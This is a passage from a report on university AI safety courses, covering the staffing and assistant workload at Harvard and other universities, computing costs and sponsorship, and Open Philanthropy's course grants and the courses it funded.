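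Harvard's second run is the best documented. Barak (2026) has posted students' notes on the first six classes on his blog. All six topics closely match topics in the 2025 schedule, so he did not have to start from scratch, but he changed the order and many of the speakers. Recursive self-improvement moved from the sixth class to the fourth, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as guests. In the economics class, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones replaced OpenAI's chief economist.

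Five Colleges lists Niekum's alignment course at UMass Amherst for autumn 2026, only one term after its previous run. The university may have renumbered its other course because it became permanent, but departments can also renumber courses for other reasons.

None of these courses is confirmed to have run three times, unless Niekum's 2024 course on human-centric machine learning counts as an earlier version of "AI Alignment". Some universities make a department choose between making a course permanent and dropping it once it has run about three times, so most of these courses have yet to face that decision. None has a known date in 2027, but many universities are still working on their spring timetables in early October.

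### The people a course needs

A teacher first needs time to prepare the course. When Grosse planned his 2024 course at Toronto, most of his lecture topics had never been part of such a course. He warned students in *About This Course* that the organisation would be "very experimental" and thanked them for being guinea pigs. A teacher can reuse some of this preparation, but less than in an older subject, as the changes to Princeton's reading list between 2023 and 2025 show.

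Courses commonly have one teacher and two assistants. Princeton University lists two graduate assistants for Hazan's seminar, and Henderson's course, Stanford's CS 120 and Wang's course at UC San Diego also had two each. Niekum had one in spring 2026. Barez had three assistants and two guest tutors at Oxford. That is a large staff for a five-day course, but it suited the laboratory work held every afternoon. At Harvard, Barak had four assistants for a class of 65 to 69.

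Supervising projects requires someone who knows the research, so the number of assistants can be misleading. Harvard's students produced about 23 final projects, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, so one round of half-hour meetings with the groups would take 11 or 12 hours. The final papers were five to ten pages each, or 115 to 230 pages in total. Rinberg, the head assistant, held most of the meetings and found he could catch up on a project quickly because he already knew the subject. An assistant from another area would probably have needed longer meetings or given worse advice.

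Rinberg also asked other researchers for project ideas and compiled them into a long list for students. The ideas included a benchmark for AI scams and a test of a theory about how misinformation spreads. Only about five projects came from the list. Rinberg was unsure whether it had been worth the effort, but he would make one again because it may have helped students who chose something else.

Students noticed how much the course depended on Rinberg. One wrote in Harvard's evaluation that a single hardworking assistant had devised the assignments while Barak and the other assistants were "rather tuned-out". Another wished the assistants other than Rinberg had been more present. These are two opinions from a large class, and other students praised the whole staff. But 9 of the 32 students who rated the feedback on their work called it fair or unsatisfactory, which suggests that even four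 assistants were not enough, or that too much of the work fell to one of them.

This makes such a course fragile, because a graduate student who knows the field well will eventually finish the degree and leave, and the next assistant may not have the same background. Rinberg expected later runs to take less of the staff's time, since the assignments and marking criteria would already exist. That would save time on writing assignments, but the staff would still have to supervise each new group's projects.

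Other kinds of assessment also take time. If Henderson's 2025 seminar had the 30 to 50 students that its debates had room for, they would have handed in at least 120 to 200 reading responses of about two pages each. His two assistants would also have had to mark a proposal, a presentation and a paper from each of 10 to 25 project teams. Henderson graded the responses for effort rather than correctness, which saves time but gives students less to learn from.

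The Toronto mathematics course bases the whole grade on a final project, which reduces the marking further but means students get no graded work back before the end. A speaker seminar needs almost no marking. A teacher with few assistants can therefore offer a course, but probably not one in which every student does supervised research.

Sharing the teaching is another way to make a course less fragile. At Tübingen, Abdelnabi teaches with two colleagues, so the course could continue if one of the three left. Its first known run was in summer 2026, and it is too early to tell whether sharing the teaching will help.

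### Paying for experiments

Computing costs less than staff. For Harvard's 2025 course, Barak offered to reimburse about $50 per group for midterm projects and $500 for each final project. Reimbursements for the 23 final projects could total at most $11,500. If the same number of groups did midterm projects, the maximum for both would be about $12,650, or less than $200 per student. Rinberg reports that most students spent much less than the limit.

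The reimbursements do not cover everything the students used, because they also received OpenAI credits, according to one of the evaluation's comments. Nobody has published the value of those credits, and it is unclear whose budget paid for the reimbursements. Another university could plan for a similar amount of computing but might have to pay for more of it.

The AI company Thinking Machines gave Wang's students at UC San Diego access to Tinker, its service for training models. Wang says the company helped make the practical homework, demonstrations and student projects possible. He also promises that recognising the sponsor does not affect the course's content or grading.

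The arrangement makes experiments possible without a large budget, but it also makes the course depend partly on a company's willingness to help again. Wang's promise covers what he teaches and how he grades, but not the more ordinary effect of students getting used to one company's product. Shibaura's course had no programming, so it avoided the expense.

### Open Philanthropy's course grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a grant programme for academics who wanted to develop new university courses. It also considered proposals to turn existing courses into free online ones. Academics in any country could apply, alone or together.

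AI alignment was only one of the subjects eligible for Open Philanthropy's funding. The others were the long-run effects of advanced AI, catastrophic biological risks, global catastrophes in general, effective altruism, and longtermism (the view that people should give significant weight to the long-term consequences of their actions). Applicants could propose other subjects relevant to Open Philanthropy's work, and critical approaches to all of these topics were welcome.

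Academics applied to Open Philanthropy for funding with a one-page outline, a few possible readings, a budget, a CV and an enrolment estimate. Other things being equal, Open Philanthropy preferred courses likely to attract many students, but it was willing to fund a small graduate seminar that was an especially good fit. The finished course could differ from the outline as long as it stayed on the proposed topic.

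Open Philanthropy's grants could cover a teacher's summer salary, payment to the university to release them from another course, graduate assistants, and up to $10,000 for guest speakers. It expected grants of roughly $30,000 to $50,000 for mid-career academics who needed salary or release from teaching. For university overheads, such as administration and buildings, it would add no more than 10% of the direct costs. Its list of expenses, which was not meant to be complete, did not mention computing.

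Open Philanthropy hoped that grantees would teach their course at least three times but did not require it. Grantees had to send it the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and a short account of how the teaching had gone. It encouraged but did not require them to put their syllabi online. Open Philanthropy should therefore have enrolment figures for courses with no public figures, including Utah's.

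Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* (2023) records a grant of $31,773 for Daniel Brown's course, dated August 2023. Brown had already taught the course in autumn 2022, so the money probably helped him improve it for the second run rather than start it, although Open Philanthropy may have agreed to the grant long before the recorded date.

The other award was larger than the indicative range. Open Philanthropy recommended $58,141 for Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois to develop "Computation and Humanity's Future", a course on alignment and other topics in computer science and philosophy. Alignment may not have been its main subject, so it is unclear whether it counts as a dedicated course.

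Open Philanthropy lists 17 entries under past grantees. The next table sorts them by title, or by the funder's description if there is no title. Levinstein's placement also depends on his award record.

| Subject | Entries | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 2 | Brown; Faroldi |
| Alignment among other subjects | 1 | Levinstein |
| Other AI subjects | 2 | Cohen (mechanistic interpretability); Moore (philosophy of AI) |
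| Longtermism or effective altruism | 8 | D'Alessandro; Elga and Baker; Nebel; Timmerman; Viciana and Monasterio Astobiza; Wilks; Woolley; Noetel |
| Other or unclear | 4 | Edmonds (practical ethics); Manley ("Changing the World"); Specter (two unnamed courses); Steinhardt, Zhang and Hernandez (forecasting) |

Three of the 17 entries are known to include alignment, or four if Cohen's course on interpretability is counted. Moore's course may also have covered it. At least eight are on longtermism or effective altruism, so the programme mostly supported courses on other subjects.

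The grants on Open Philanthropy's list explain very little of the growth in safety courses. Only one of the 27 dedicated courses, Brown's, is on the list, and it existed before the recorded award. Hazan, Grosse, Henderson, Lamparth and Barak are not on the list, and Sadigh's travel money was a separate grant. Open Philanthropy may have left some grantees off, and Faroldi's course could be a 28th dedicated course if it carried university credit, but neither would change the result much.

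The funder may have had more influence through research grants. Hazan received $500,000 for work on game-theoretic alignment, about as much as 10 to 17 course grants in the indicative range. Brown received $140,000 for alignment research, more than four times his course grant. Grants of that size can give professors a reason to move into a field, and they can pay the doctoral students who later assist with courses. But there is no direct evidence that either research grant led to a course, and Hazan might have taught his without the grant.

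The course programme has closed "for the foreseeable future". Open Philanthropy has not given a reason on the programme's page, and the date of the closure is unknown. The list of grantees doesn't show how many ran their courses the hoped-for three times, though Brown has two runs on record.

### An offer to copy Harvard's course

After Harvard's 2025 course ended, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented on Rinberg's report that they wanted more universities to run the seminar. The grantmaker invited interested faculty members and graduate students to fill in a form, and said Coefficient Giving might be able to help with "administrative costs". The comment included no amount or deadline.

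The old programme had paid academics to develop their own courses, while this offer was for versions of an existing course. Copying the Harvard course would save a teacher some of the hardest preparation, because its staff had published the syllabus, recordings, assignments and marking criteria. Including graduate students could also help, since the Harvard course relied heavily on one.

No course is known to have come from the offer so far. Rinberg wrote that conversations about similar courses elsewhere had already started, but he did not name the universities. Most of them probably could not have used the money before autumn 2026, and a teacher would have little reason to mention administrative help on a course page.

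The main difficulty is finding someone who can tell 20 groups of students whether their experiments make sense. Money for administration would not solve this, and neither would copying Harvard's assignments, which a university can do in an afternoon.
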